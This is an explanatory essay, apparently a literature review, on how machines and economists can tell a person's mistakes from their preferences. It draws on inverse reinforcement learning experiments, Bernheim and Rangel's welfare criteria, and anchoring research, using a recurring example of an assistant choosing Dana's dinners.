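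They tested 12 kinds of simulated demonstrator on 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. Some demonstrators planned perfectly, and others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to temptation. Each kind came with and without random noise. A neural network learned how the demonstrator planned and then inferred what each square was worth. The score was the share of the available reward that an ideal planner would earn by acting on the inferred values.

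The table also gives results for the "naive" demonstrator without noise, who doesn't foresee temptation and is the most like Dana.

| What the program assumed | Reward, average of all demonstrators (%) | Reward, naive demonstrator (%) | Naive demonstrator's actions predicted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The demonstrator is optimal | 67.0 | 86.4 | 60.1 |
| The demonstrator is noisily rational | 79.7 | 74.4 | 59.4 |
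| Nothing fixed, but the true rewards are known for 7,000 of 8,000 tasks | 89.5 | 91.1 | 58.6 |
| The demonstrator is close to optimal, with the details left to learn | 86.4 | 87.5 | 61.8 |
| Nothing about how well the demonstrator plans | 2.6 | 2.6 | 71.1 |

The last row illustrates the unidentifiability theorem. Without the assumption that the demonstrator was at all good at getting what it wanted, the program predicted actions best but learned almost nothing about the rewards.

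Learning helped less against bias than the averages suggest. Across the five biased demonstrators without noise, assuming optimality earned 86.4 per cent and learning from known rewards earned 86.5. Most of the gain came from noisy demonstrators. Shah and colleagues suggest that a biased demonstrator who still ends up at the best square reveals where that square is, but Dana may never reveal what she wants in this way. The neural network was also an imperfect planner. With an optimal demonstrator, an exact planner earned 98.1 per cent and the network 86.9, so they concluded that the approximation lost more reward than learning the bias gained.

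### When mistakes are informative

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that a program with the correct error model can often learn more from an irrational person than from a perfectly rational one. They simulated eight kinds of irrationality, including optimism, short-sightedness and an illusion of control, in small random environments. Seven of the eight had some setting at which the program learned more than it could from a rational person. The exception was a distorted response to gains and losses.

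Their driving example shows why. A far-sighted driver merges between two cars whether or not she cares much about speed, so her merging doesn't show how much she cares. A short-sighted driver swerves off the road to overtake if she cares a lot about speed, and merges if she cares less. With four possible sets of preferences, guessing gives the true one a probability of 25 per cent. The program was still at about 25 per cent after watching a driver who planned seven steps ahead, but it reached a geometric average of about 50 per cent after watching one who planned three steps ahead.

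The benefit depends on a suitable error model. When the program treated biased people as noisily rational, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guess. In one case, a short-sighted walker took a small reward nearby because a larger one was too far away to notice, and the program inferred that the small one was nearly as good.

An approximate model was often enough, though. In many cases, a program given the type of bias but not its strength still did much better than one that modeled the person as noisily rational. So did a program that modeled the person as short-sighted but used the wrong formula for it.

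### How small an error can do damage

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether a machine with a nearly correct model of a person's errors will always infer nearly correctly what the person wants. Their first theorem shows that it won't when actions are continuous, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any record of behaviour and any margin of error, however small, there is a possible person who behaves within that margin of the assumed model, yet the squared error in the reward inferred for them is more than half the largest possible. The proof changes the person's behaviour only in tiny intervals around the recorded actions. Hong and colleagues consider such a person contrived and unlikely to occur in practice.

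Their second theorem is more encouraging. If θ* stands for the numbers that describe the true reward and θ̃ for the program's estimate, then

average of ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × D,

where D is the average difference between the person's real choices and the assumed ones, in the situations the person actually reaches. Halving the error in the model halves the bound. If D is 0.01 and c is 0.5, the squared error is at most 0.04 on average. If c is 0.001, the bound is 20, which may be too large to promise anything.

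The number c comes from strong log-concavity, an assumption this result depends on. Roughly, once an action becomes less likely as a reward grows, it must not become more likely again as the reward grows further. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because chocolate improves. But a host who cares a little about a dinner party may cook, while one who cares enormously may panic and order in. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which the assumption fails. They also assume that only one reward fits the data best, which rules out the ambiguity that the unidentifiability theorem is about.

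In their simulations, small errors in the model led to small errors in the inferred reward. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. As the researchers shifted the assumed model from a near-perfect pilot towards an imitation of these players, the program's estimate of the pad's location steadily improved.

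Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate are less optimistic in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They call a model robust to a particular error if every reward a program could infer despite that error is equivalent to the true one, for example if both rank all policies in the same order. Noisy rationality is robust in this sense when only β is wrong, since that merely rescales the rewards.

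Errors about how much a person discounts the future are much more serious. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. They prove that if the assumed discount rate is wrong by any amount, no one can guarantee a distance below 0.5, which they describe as very large. The same holds for errors about how actions affect the world.

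Suppose, as a simplified example, that a program assumes a person gives next year's rewards 95 per cent of the weight of this year's. It then treats giving up 95 units of reward now for 100 next year as neutral, so it can add a million such trades to its account of what the person wants without changing any prediction. If the true figure is 96 per cent, each trade is worth one unit to the person, and the million trades may outweigh everything else in the account.

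Skalse and Abate also criticize the favourable theorem. They call strong log-concavity "rather opaque" and object to measuring error by the distance between two rewards' numbers. Two rewards can be close on that measure because both are tiny, yet rank all policies in opposite orders. Their own results concern the worst case and don't show that a typical program goes badly wrong. They suggest that ruling out some rewards in advance might avoid the problem, provided the true reward isn't among them. For Dana, the contrast between β and discounting matters more than the dispute over the theorem, because the question about her is how much weight the evening should have against the morning.

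### Recent work

Newer guarantees also depend on people's mistakes being limited. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a demonstrator who is slightly mistaken about the objective as someone who skilfully pursues a nearby reward. A machine using the learned reward then performs about as well in new settings as the demonstrator would. This is enough for a machine meant to match an expert, but not for one meant to do better than Dana.

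The study by Abdel Sadek and colleagues of people who are still discovering their tastes makes a similar assumption, that a person eventually stops making serious mistakes. A program can therefore find the best option by taking whatever the person chose last. But if Dana's evening order is a mistake, she has repeated it every night for a year, and the program would wrongly identify it as her best option.

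Some researchers now test richer error models on real people. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) uses a model in which the number of steps a person looks ahead varies with the situation. This raised the share of actions predicted correctly from 54.9 to 64.7 per cent for 52 people crossing a simulated road, and from 62.9 to 71.8 per cent for 47 people overtaking on a simulated motorway. The model's measures of foresight also correlated with the participants' own reports of anxiety and impulsivity, which is some independent evidence that it captures how they plan. The study had no such check on what they wanted, and Shah's experiment showed that a model can predict actions better and still infer useless rewards.

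The same problem affects RLHF, the training of AI systems on human judgments. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes estimating how rational an annotator is likely to be when making each judgment, and giving less weight to judgments where that estimate is low. This reduces the influence of a biased judgment but doesn't reverse it, so the system would still learn a bias that most annotators share.

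In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many annotators' answers don't express preferences, because people make up opinions on the spot or read the same question differently. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6 per cent of prompts, so the choice of error model matters in practice. But consistency is only one possible sign of a genuine preference, and Dana would pass a consistency test both in the morning and in the evening.

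### Who supplied the right answer

Chan and colleagues simulated people instead of recruiting them because researchers can't choose which biases a volunteer has and have no direct access to what the volunteer wants. To learn that by asking, researchers would have to assume which biases affect the answers, and if they assumed wrong, they would "remain deluded about the subjects' true preferences."

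In most of these experiments, the researchers chose the true reward themselves. Shah and colleagues assigned values to the squares, and Hong and colleagues decided where the landing pad was. A high score means that the program recovered a standard the researchers had supplied. Evans and colleagues used human judges instead and wrote that finding an alternative to this was a priority for future work.

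Suppose one laboratory simulates a Dana who wants to cook but gives in to temptation every evening, and another simulates a Dana who wants takeaway but gets carried away by good intentions every morning. Each laboratory gives its program a correct model of its own Dana's error, so both programs could recover the rewards perfectly. If the laboratories swapped programs, both programs would get the rewards backwards but still predict every meal, because the two Danas behave identically.

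The experiments support premise 2, since programs with a poor error model often infer people's preferences incorrectly. They also give some support to critics of premise 5, because knowing the type of bias was often enough without knowing its exact strength. But Dana's assistant doesn't know the type of bias.

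## How economists separate mistakes from preferences

Economists who advise governments on taxes and pensions can't decide in advance what people want, the way researchers do when they simulate a person. For more than half a century, they have usually judged what is good for people by what people choose. In an example from the economist Douglas Bernheim, if Norma would choose a salad over a sandwich, she is better off with the salad, and a policy that gets her the salad helps her.

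This works as long as people choose consistently. But behavioural economists have found many cases in which a person offered the same options chooses differently depending on the frame, which is some feature of how or when the choice is presented. For example, voters favour the names at the top of a ballot. Bernheim and Taubinsky (2018), in *Behavioral Public Economics*, mention studies in which the weather at the moment of choosing affected decisions that had no immediate consequences, and they know of no objective reason to say that rain distorts people's judgment and sunshine doesn't, or the reverse.

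If economists define a mistake as a choice that goes against a person's true preferences, they have to identify the mistakes before they can infer the preferences, because they would infer them from the choices that aren't mistakes. Bernheim and Taubinsky call this the "circularity trap".

### Ranking options without an error model

Some economists, including Robert Sugden, responded by giving up on choice as a measure of welfare. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, still used choice to measure welfare but stopped trying to infer underlying preferences from it. In their view, choices can guide us "because they are choices, not because they reflect something else."

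They describe a choice situation as a pair (X, d), where X is the set of options and d is the frame. Their criterion for a better option is:

*x is better than y if the person never chooses y in any situation where x is available.*

Bernheim and Rangel's method gives the same ranking as standard economics if a person's choices are consistent. If the choices conflict, the method leaves some pairs of options unranked, and Bernheim and Rangel accept that.

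The criterion can never rank options in a circle. Suppose it ranked cooking above takeaway, takeaway above tinned soup, and soup above cooking. If Dana were offered all three, she couldn't choose takeaway, because cooking is available. She couldn't choose soup, because takeaway is available, or cooking, because soup is. She would have to choose nothing, which contradicts the assumption that people choose something from every menu.

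The criterion also never overrules a choice. If Dana picks an option from a menu in any frame that counts, nothing else on that menu ranks above it. Bernheim and Rangel prove that any other criterion with this property ranks fewer pairs of options.

For Dana, the time of day is the frame. She chooses cooking over takeaway in the morning and the reverse in the evening, so neither is better. This conclusion doesn't depend on why she changes her mind, so it requires no error model.

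An assistant can still learn something from the criterion. Suppose Dana never orders takeaway, at any hour, when a fifteen-minute meal kit is on offer. The kit is then better than takeaway, and the assistant has found an improvement without deciding whether her morning or evening choices are right. Adding money to an option can also produce a ranking. Suppose she would pay at most £3 in the morning to cook instead of ordering takeaway, and at most £5 in the evening to order takeaway instead of cooking. Cooking plus £6 is then better than takeaway, and takeaway plus £4 is better than cooking, because she would agree to both swaps at both times. Adding less than £5 to cooking, or less than £3 to takeaway, leaves the two dinners unranked.

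A government that can't tell which option is better can often leave things as they are, but an assistant in charge of the shopping can't, because buying nothing is also a decision.

### Leaving some choices out

To get a firmer answer, an economist can disregard some of the choices. Bernheim and Rangel call the remaining choices the welfare-relevant domain. Removing choices can only add rankings, because it leaves fewer occasions when the person might have chosen the other option.

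| Choices in Dana's welfare-relevant domain | Result |
|---|---|
| Morning and evening | Neither dinner is better |
| Morning only | Cooking is better |
| Evening only | Takeaway is better |

Excluding the evening choice treats it as an error, so a list of choices to ignore is itself an error model. Dana's behaviour gives equal support to a list that excludes the earlier choice instead. Bernheim and Rangel discuss a person who, like Dana, prefers one option in advance and another when the moment comes. Some people would trust the earlier choice because they think distance protects it from lapses of self-control. Others would trust the later one because they think people over-intellectualize a reward beforehand and appreciate it properly only when it is in front of them. Bernheim and Rangel write that choice patterns alone can't settle the dispute.

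Economists often decide what counts as a mistake by how they label a model. In quasi-hyperbolic discounting, a person multiplies the value of everything that isn't immediate by a number β below 1. Suppose cooking takes Dana 6 units of effort in the evening and brings her benefits worth 8 units later. Suppose also that β is 0.7 and that she doesn't discount the future in any other way. In the evening the effort is immediate, so she compares 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 with 6 and orders takeaway. In the morning the effort and the benefits are both in the future, so she compares 5.6 with 0.7 × 6 = 4.2 and plans to cook.

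Many economists call β a "present bias" and judge people's welfare as if β were 1, which makes cooking the right choice. Bernheim replies that the same equation fits someone who is happiest living in the moment and thinks too much when planning ahead. He accepts that addiction is a problem, because separate evidence supports that, but he doesn't accept that every change of mind over time is a failure. He wonders whether economists who favour the usual reading are "successful workaholics" who want everybody else to live as they do.

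Letting Dana decide which of her choices counts would not settle the disagreement, because she has to make that decision at some particular time. If she makes it before the evening, Bernheim and Rangel point out, it is another choice at a distance, and the two sides disagree about whether to trust those. A further choice about which of her choices should decide would have the same problem.

Going with the majority is no easier, because there is more than one way to count. Dana would rather cook at most hours of the day, but most times when she decides what to eat, she orders takeaway. A rare frame may also be the best one, for example if someone understands their options only when a friend explains them.

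### Misunderstanding as the test

Bernheim and Rangel think excluding a choice is sometimes justified. Suppose someone picks one option when they hear both described aloud, and the other when part of the description is in writing. If the room was too dark to read in, we should go by the choice they made when they heard both descriptions. The evidence for this is the lighting, so we don't need a theory of what they want.

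In 2016 Bernheim developed this idea into a general test. A choice is a mistake if the person understood the options in a way that conflicts with information they already had, and if they would choose one of the other options without that misunderstanding.

In his example, Norma has looked into a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears, but misremembers the pears as bananas. She picks the yellow box because she likes bananas better than apples. Her false memory alone doesn't make the choice a mistake, since she may also like pears better than apples. But if she looks inside again and switches to the red box, her original choice was a mistake. This test isn't circular, because it doesn't refer to her true preferences.

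Under this test, regret alone doesn't show that a choice was a mistake. If Norma opens the yellow box and says she wishes she had picked the red one, she may just have changed her mind. But if she says she forgot there were pears inside, she has identified a misunderstanding.

The test can also help estimate how much money a mistake could lose someone. Suppose one investment pays whatever $10 grows to at 6 per cent a day for 15 days, and another pays $24 after 15 days. They are worth practically the same, since $10 × 1.06¹⁵ is $23.97. Norman would pay up to $15 for the first and $20 for the second. If he also fails a quiz on compound interest, there is good reason to disregard the $15. His mistake could then lose him up to $5, because he would turn down the first investment at prices between $15 and $20 that he would have paid if he had understood it.

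Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi (2015) used pairs like this to evaluate a course in financial education. Participants learned a good deal about compound interest and reported using what they had learned. But by Bernheim's account, their choices responded only to the motivational parts of the course. They became keener on the complicated investments whether or not they had been undervaluing them, and on the whole they were no better off. An evaluation based only on quiz scores, or on whether people invested more, would have made the course look successful.

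### Whether the test avoids judging ends

Bernheim separates judgments about what we want for its own sake from judgments about how to get it. He thinks behavioural economics has found many faults in the second kind and none in the first. Bernheim and Taubinsky add that anyone who objects to a person's choice must be claiming that the person misunderstands which options are available, misunderstands what they lead to, fails to pick the best one by their own standards, or has the wrong aims. Bernheim's test covers misunderstandings but does not judge aims. Bernheim and Taubinsky suspect that complaints about "weakness of will" are often disagreements about aims.

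The test helps Dana's assistant because Dana can buy vegetables without eating a home-cooked dinner. If she stops buying them once she has seen how rarely she cooks, the earlier purchases were mistakes.

But suppose the assistant could get her to cook by blocking takeaway orders after six. The choice would then be between the two dinners themselves, and she understands both. Her morning and evening choices both pass Bernheim's test, so he ranks neither dinner above the other and avoids judging her ends.

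Even so, some value judgments remain, including the presumption that an informed choice deserves deference. Bernheim defends it by arguing that a person's life is their own and that nobody else has direct access to how they feel. These are good reasons, but they are moral and philosophical, and he acknowledges that one can argue against deferring to a sadist.

Another is the decision about what counts as a frame. Bernheim and Rangel treat the time of choosing as a frame, but they treat hunger as part of what makes a meal good or bad for someone. Dana's tiredness at seven could be a frame that distorts her view of dinner, or it could make cooking a worse way to spend that evening. Her choices can't settle this, because an economist has to describe the options before recording any choices between them. To help draw the line, Bernheim suggests looking at how a condition like tiredness affects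 choice, asking people what they care about, or introspecting.

The boundary between aims and means also depends on how one describes the aim. If Dana wants noodles, ordering them serves her aim. But if she wants a good evening, the noodles are a means, and she could be wrong that they will help. An assistant that describes her aims very generally could find a misunderstanding behind almost any choice she makes.

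### What a bet can reveal

Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin (2008) showed that, given the right assumptions, choices alone can sometimes reveal a mistake. Bernheim describes their example of a gambler who bets repeatedly on a fair coin. After a run of heads, he will pay less for a bet on heads, apparently because he thinks tails is due.

Suppose that after a fair coin lands heads three times, a gambler will pay 40 pence for a ticket worth £1 if the next toss is heads, and 60 pence for one worth £1 if it is tails. If a pound is worth the same to him either way, he must think the chance of heads is 40 per cent, when it is actually 50. But he would offer the same prices if he knew the coin was fair and enjoyed a win on tails one and a half times as much as a win on heads. To find the mistake, an economist has to know the true odds and assume that the gambler doesn't care which side comes up.

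Bernheim proposes a way to avoid some of this. An experimenter could rename the sides of the coin before each toss, calling heads "dogs" on one toss and "Wilma" on the next, without telling the gambler which name means which side. The bets are the same as before, but he can no longer think that tails is due. If the prices he will pay no longer depend on earlier tosses, his original prices came from his misunderstanding of chance.

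A similar approach can work when nobody knows the true odds. Suppose a student will pay $60 for a ticket that pays $100 if she passes a physics test. She remembers passing 70 per cent of her recent science tests, but she passed 90 per cent. When she is told this, she offers $80. If further questions turn up no other error, $80 is the better guide to what the ticket is worth to her, even though nobody knows her chance of passing.

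Without outside facts like these, economists can agree on every prediction and still disagree about what a person wants. Bernheim imagines a model in which people give each option two scores, rule out every option whose first score is too low, and pick the remaining option with the highest second score. In his example, Norman thinks the first score measures how good an option is and the second measures how eye-catching it is. Norma thinks the reverse, and Felicity thinks both scores measure things that people want. Armstrong's unlabelled diagram of an agent presents much the same difficulty.

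Some wants may never show up in choices. Bernheim and Taubinsky adapt an example from Kőszegi and Rabin in which Norma divides money between herself and a friend. She can't bear to be responsible for leaving her friend with nothing, so she always splits it equally, but she secretly wishes someone else would decide and give her all of it. Her choices can't reveal this, because she is responsible for whatever she chooses. An assistant that makes decisions for people should take this case seriously, because Dana might feel guilty about ordering noodles but be delighted if they arrived without her ordering them.

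### Comparing people with better-informed choosers

Another method is to find a situation in which people see their options clearly and use their choices there as the standard. Raj Chetty, Adam Looney and Kory Kroft (2009) did this with sales taxes, which American shops often add at the till. They found that people buy less when the shelf price includes the tax, although the total is the same. To judge what is good for shoppers, they used the choices shoppers make when they see the full price.

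Suppose the label on a hairbrush shows a price of $10, the tax is 70 cents, and a shopper values the brush at $10.40. If she overlooks the tax, she buys the brush and loses 30 cents. If the label shows the full $10.70, she doesn't buy it.

Bernheim finds this approach legitimate but thinks the study assumes the mistake instead of proving it. The researchers surveyed shoppers leaving the store and found that they knew about the tax. The shoppers may have forgotten it at the shelf, but that would need separate evidence. Alternatively, a label that includes the tax may put people off by making them think about handing money to the government. In that case, the two labels bring out different attitudes and neither choice is an error.

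An experimenter can also create the informed choice directly. Bernheim and Taubinsky cite a study by Hunt Allcott and Taubinsky (2015) that reframed people's choice between light bulbs. This method is appealing because it requires no theory of how people think. If a shopper offers $2 more for an efficient bulb after seeing what each bulb costs to run, $2 is an estimate of how much she had undervalued it. But this holds only if she offered more because the new presentation informed her, not because it pressured her.

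When experiments are impractical, researchers sometimes use experts as the standard, for example by treating doctors' choices of medicine as what patients would choose if they knew more. Bernheim and Taubinsky warn that experts may have different tastes or make their own mistakes. Medical training might encourage hypochondria, for example. A chef who cooks at home every night knows more about food than Dana does but probably also enjoys cooking more, so the chef's dinners are a poor guide to hers.

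### What a default can reveal

Goldin and Reck (2015) studied what economists can learn when people's choices vary with a default, the option they get if they do nothing. Suppose one employer enrols its workers in a pension unless they opt out, and 80 per cent stay in. Another employer, with similar workers, enrols only those who sign up, and 40 per cent do. If nobody goes against a default just because it is the default, 40 per cent of workers would save under either default, 20 per cent would save under neither, and the other 40 per cent would follow the default.

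Among the 60 per cent who choose consistently, two thirds want the pension. The other 40 per cent follow the default, so their choices don't show what they want, and the share of all workers who want the pension could be anywhere from 40 to 80 per cent. To get a single figure, an economist has to assume something about the workers who follow the default, such as that they want the same things as consistent workers of the same age and income. Bernheim and Taubinsky write that Goldin and Reck's methods can sometimes recover people's preferences without strong assumptions about bias, but apply only in limited cases.

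They also cite theoretical work by Benkert and Netzer on how much can be learned from modest assumptions about decision-making. This matters for nudging, which means steering people towards better choices by changing how their options are presented but not the options themselves. In the pension example, a new default affects only the 40 per cent of workers who follow defaults. A nudger therefore most needs to know what those workers want, but their choices don't reveal it.

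Bernheim's solution is to look for a third frame in which people clearly understand their options. Norman saves nothing if left alone, and 10 per cent of his income if he sees advertisements with happy retirees on cruise ships. Neither choice reflects much understanding. Suppose he works through the decision with an adviser who explains the consequences but recommends nothing. He decides to save 8 per cent, and says he would choose 10 per cent over nothing if those were his only options. Judged by his informed choices, the advertisements are better for him than being left alone, but not as good as saving 8 per cent.

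This is an attractive model for an AI assistant, which could give everyone that kind of advice cheaply. But the assistant would have to explain without steering people's choices, and it would help Norman more than Dana, who already understands her dinner choices.

### Asking people to reconsider

Researchers can also show people their own inconsistent choices and see how they respond. When Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory, noticed that one of his choices between gambles conflicted with his theory, he reversed it. He wrote in 1954, "I have corrected an error."

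Slovic and Tversky's 1974 study of the Allais paradox found that people kept breaking one of the rules of expected utility theory even after reading arguments for it. In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) write that most researchers came to see such choices as real preferences rather than errors. They also note that many of the early experiments were small, gave people little or no reason to choose carefully, and left the experimenter to guide the discussion.

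Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, designed a more careful test with 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University. The test used six rules of consistent choice. Under one of them, transitivity, anyone who picks A over B and B over C should also pick A over C. Participants could let each rule make a choice for them, with real money at stake, or choose for themselves. They accepted the rules about 85 per cent of the time. To check that participants weren't agreeing with everything, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule, such as picking C over A in the same circumstances. Participants accepted those only about 10 per cent of the time.

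The participants then made 33 choices between gambles that the researchers had selected to lead them to break the rules. For example, someone might choose between a 20 per cent chance of $10, a 40 per cent chance of $6, and a 20 per cent chance of $7. If they pick the first gamble from all three but switch to the second when the third is removed, they break the rule that removing an option they didn't want shouldn't affect their choice. Accepting a rule didn't help people follow it. Those who had accepted a rule broke it 30 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who hadn't, a difference that was not statistically significant.

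Finally, participants saw each conflict between a rule they had accepted and a choice they had made. They could change the choice, drop the rule, do both, or do neither. In 47 per cent of conflicts they changed their choices to fit the rule, in 13 per cent they dropped the rule and kept their choices, and in 37 per cent they did neither.

Someone who changes a choice to fit the rule is treating it as a mistake by a standard they have accepted, so the economist doesn't have to supply one. If they drop the rule instead, they stand by the choice, and calling it a mistake would mean imposing the rule on them. The 37 per cent are harder to interpret because they may not have followed the explanation, may not have cared, or may have liked the rule in general but not in that case.

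Nielsen and Rehbeck assume that people's later decisions are closer to what they want, because they make them with more information. That seems right for small gambles. But Bernheim and Taubinsky warn that pointing out an inconsistency can push people to resolve a real conflict because they think the experimenter expects it. Nielsen and Rehbeck tried to prevent this by using neutral wording and treating the opposite rules in the same way.

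Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the data using those opposite rules. Participants changed their choices in 47 per cent of conflicts with the ordinary rules (218 of 468), but in only 20 per cent of conflicts with the opposite rules (25 of 124). Overall, this supports the original conclusion. But when Bayle and colleagues analysed each of the six rules separately, they found a clear difference for only two, transitivity and the rule about removing an unwanted option. They then tested the latter rule online with 451 new participants and confirmed the result, though the effects were smaller.

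The Allais paradox involves a rule called independence. Roughly, if someone prefers one gamble to another, combining each with the same third gamble shouldn't change that preference. Nielsen and Rehbeck had run their own online experiment on this rule. People changed their choices to fit independence in 31 per cent of conflicts, and to fit its opposite in 31 per cent too. Some may have wanted to be consistent with whatever they had agreed to earlier. Bayle and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the more complicated rules are hard to apply and people don't recognize a violation even when someone points it out.

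Humphrey and Kruse (2024) repeated the older kind of test and again found that people kept violating independence after hearing Savage's arguments for it. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) compares their approach with Nielsen and Rehbeck's and describes both as involving some "education" or "preaching". More than fifty years of experiments have not settled whether people who violate independence are making a mistake by their own standards.

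Nielsen and Rehbeck think researchers could also use their method to study rules about time. Dana might accept the rule that the time at which she chooses shouldn't affect which dinner she wants tonight. If the researchers showed her that she breaks this rule every day, the rule would let her fix the conflict by giving up either her morning plan or her evening order. Which one she gives up may depend on whether they ask her after breakfast or at seven in the evening.

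## Whether there is a settled preference beneath the mistakes

If Dana would disown her evening order when asked after breakfast, and her morning plan when asked at seven, perhaps neither answer reflects a preference she already had. Correcting her errors can reveal what she wants only if she still has a definite preference once the errors are gone. A settled preference that is supposed to lie beneath inconsistent or mistaken choices is called a latent preference. Many psychologists think people instead construct many of their preferences as they choose, depending on what they are attending to, how the question is put, and what they remember choosing before.

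If Dana has a latent preference about dinner, an assistant that can't identify it is missing a fact about her. If she constructs a new preference each time, there may be no such fact.

### Prices from a social security number

The best-known evidence that preferences are constructed comes from Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec's *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003). They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. For each product, the students wrote down whether they would buy it for a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then the most they would pay for it. The answers mattered because some students would have to buy a product on the terms they had given.

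Students with the highest fifth of numbers offered an average of $55.64 for the keyboard, and those with the lowest fifth offered $16.09. But more than 95 per cent valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball. They seemed to know which product they liked better without knowing how much either was worth to them. This combination of orderly comparisons and arbitrary prices is called *coherent arbitrariness*.

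To rule out explanations such as the students not knowing what keyboards cost, Ariely and colleagues played 132 people an unpleasant 30-second noise and asked how much money they would need to hear it again. Those who had first considered a hypothetical payment of 50 cents wanted about 60 cents on average, while those who had considered 10 cents wanted about 40. They all knew what the noise was like, and the effect persisted after they heard it repeatedly.

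Ariely and colleagues suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices. Someone might be sure that a bottle of wine is worth more than $5 and less than $30 to her. If asked whether she would pay $25, she has to choose an answer, and she then keeps her later answers consistent with it. Her choices will seem to come from a stable preference, even though the first was partly an accident. *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, which discusses the same experiment, concludes that one person could value the same item at $10 or at $30 depending on such accidents.

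Later experiments mostly found smaller effects. *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, 2012) found very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) reported three new experiments and compared them with earlier ones. In the original study, students with the highest numbers offered about 3.5 times as much for the keyboard as those with the lowest. The ratio was 1.3 in the first of the new experiments and 0.9 in the study by Fudenberg and colleagues, which was the only one to find no overall effect. Yoon and colleagues tested several differences in procedure, but none explained the gap.

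The noise experiment is also disputed. Maniadis, Tufano and List repeated it and reported that it failed to replicate, but Uri, Joe and Leif (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, argued that the new results were entirely consistent with the old ones. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, which combines 2,601 results, finds that anchors have a large effect on judgments in general. But it finds evidence that the effect shrinks or disappears when the anchor is a random number or when people have an incentive to answer carefully, and the social security experiment met both conditions.

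Across the experiments on buying goods, Yoon and colleagues estimate an average correlation of 0.27 between the arbitrary number and the price offered, so the number accounts for about 7 per cent of the variation in prices. It should have no influence at all, but much of the remaining variation could still reflect people's own tastes.

The experiments also can't rule out that people have an underlying price, which the anchor distorts. People in the noise experiment who had considered no payment beforehand asked for about 44 cents. That could be their underlying price, or it may have been influenced by a chart everyone had seen of the payments the computer might offer, from 5 cents to a dollar.

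### When two ways of asking disagree

Preference reversals are harder to explain as distortions than anchoring is, because an anchor is an outside influence, while reversals arise between two ordinary ways of asking what someone prefers. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic described the classic case in 1971. Suppose one gamble offers a 90 per cent chance of £10 and another offers a 10 per cent chance of £90, so both are worth £9 on average. Many people offered such a pair choose the safer gamble but ask for more money to sell the riskier one, so their choices and their prices rank the gambles in opposite orders.

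Some reversals have a simple explanation. Ariely and colleagues mention a study in which one political candidate would bring 1,000 jobs to a district, and another would bring 5,000 but had a conviction for drink-driving. People who judged the candidates separately favoured the first, while those who compared them side by side favoured the second, probably because 5,000 jobs is hard to assess without another figure to compare it with. There is a case for trusting the side-by-side judgment here because the comparison supplies information, whereas with the gambles people have the same information both times.

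Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, discuss two more cases. In one, the median value placed on a coffee mug was $3.12 among students who could choose between the mug and money, and $7.12 among students who were given the mug and could sell it back, although both groups could leave with either the mug or money. It seems irrational to value a mug more than twice as highly because you were given it first, but that doesn't tell us whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

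The other case is closer to Dana's. Workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later, and those who chose in the late afternoon, when most were hungrier, were more likely to pick something unhealthy. This held whatever time of day the snack would arrive. Their hunger when choosing didn't predict how hungry they would be a week later, so it looks like a poor reason to choose a chocolate bar, but that doesn't show they really wanted an apple.

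### The rational agent inside

Many economists treat such inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without them. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this preference purification. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who popularized nudging, describe bad decisions as ones people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

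Infante and colleagues object that this approach treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell, which gives the agent poor information and carries out its decisions badly. Psychologists can study the shell, but the economists assume that the inner agent has consistent preferences without explaining how it forms them or why they should be consistent.

Infante and colleagues test the assumption by imagining Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. They also imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also perfect self-control, enormous intelligence and all the available information. If Sunstein and Thaler are right, SuperReasoner's choice would reveal Joe's latent preference.

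SuperReasoner knows exactly how much the fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but this doesn't tell him how to weigh health against enjoyment. If his reasons leave the question open, he still feels drawn to whatever is at the front of the counter, and following that inclination breaks no rule of reasoning. He may therefore choose as inconsistently as Joe does. Even if a rational person must rank every pair of options, SuperReasoner would have to invent a ranking that was never latent in Joe.

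Some psychologists distinguish the fast, automatic part of the mind, System 1, from the slow, reflective part, System 2. Infante and colleagues argue against locating the inner agent in System 2, because it evolved later and may mainly help System 1 with difficult problems. Nothing in the theory implies that System 2 could produce a complete set of consistent preferences by itself.

Some choices still count as mistakes under this criticism. Infante and colleagues accept that households choosing between energy suppliers want to pay less for the same energy, so a household that picks a more expensive tariff has probably made a mistake. Prices rank the tariffs in a way that doesn't depend on anyone's state of mind, but there is no such ranking for cake and fruit, or for Dana's two dinners.

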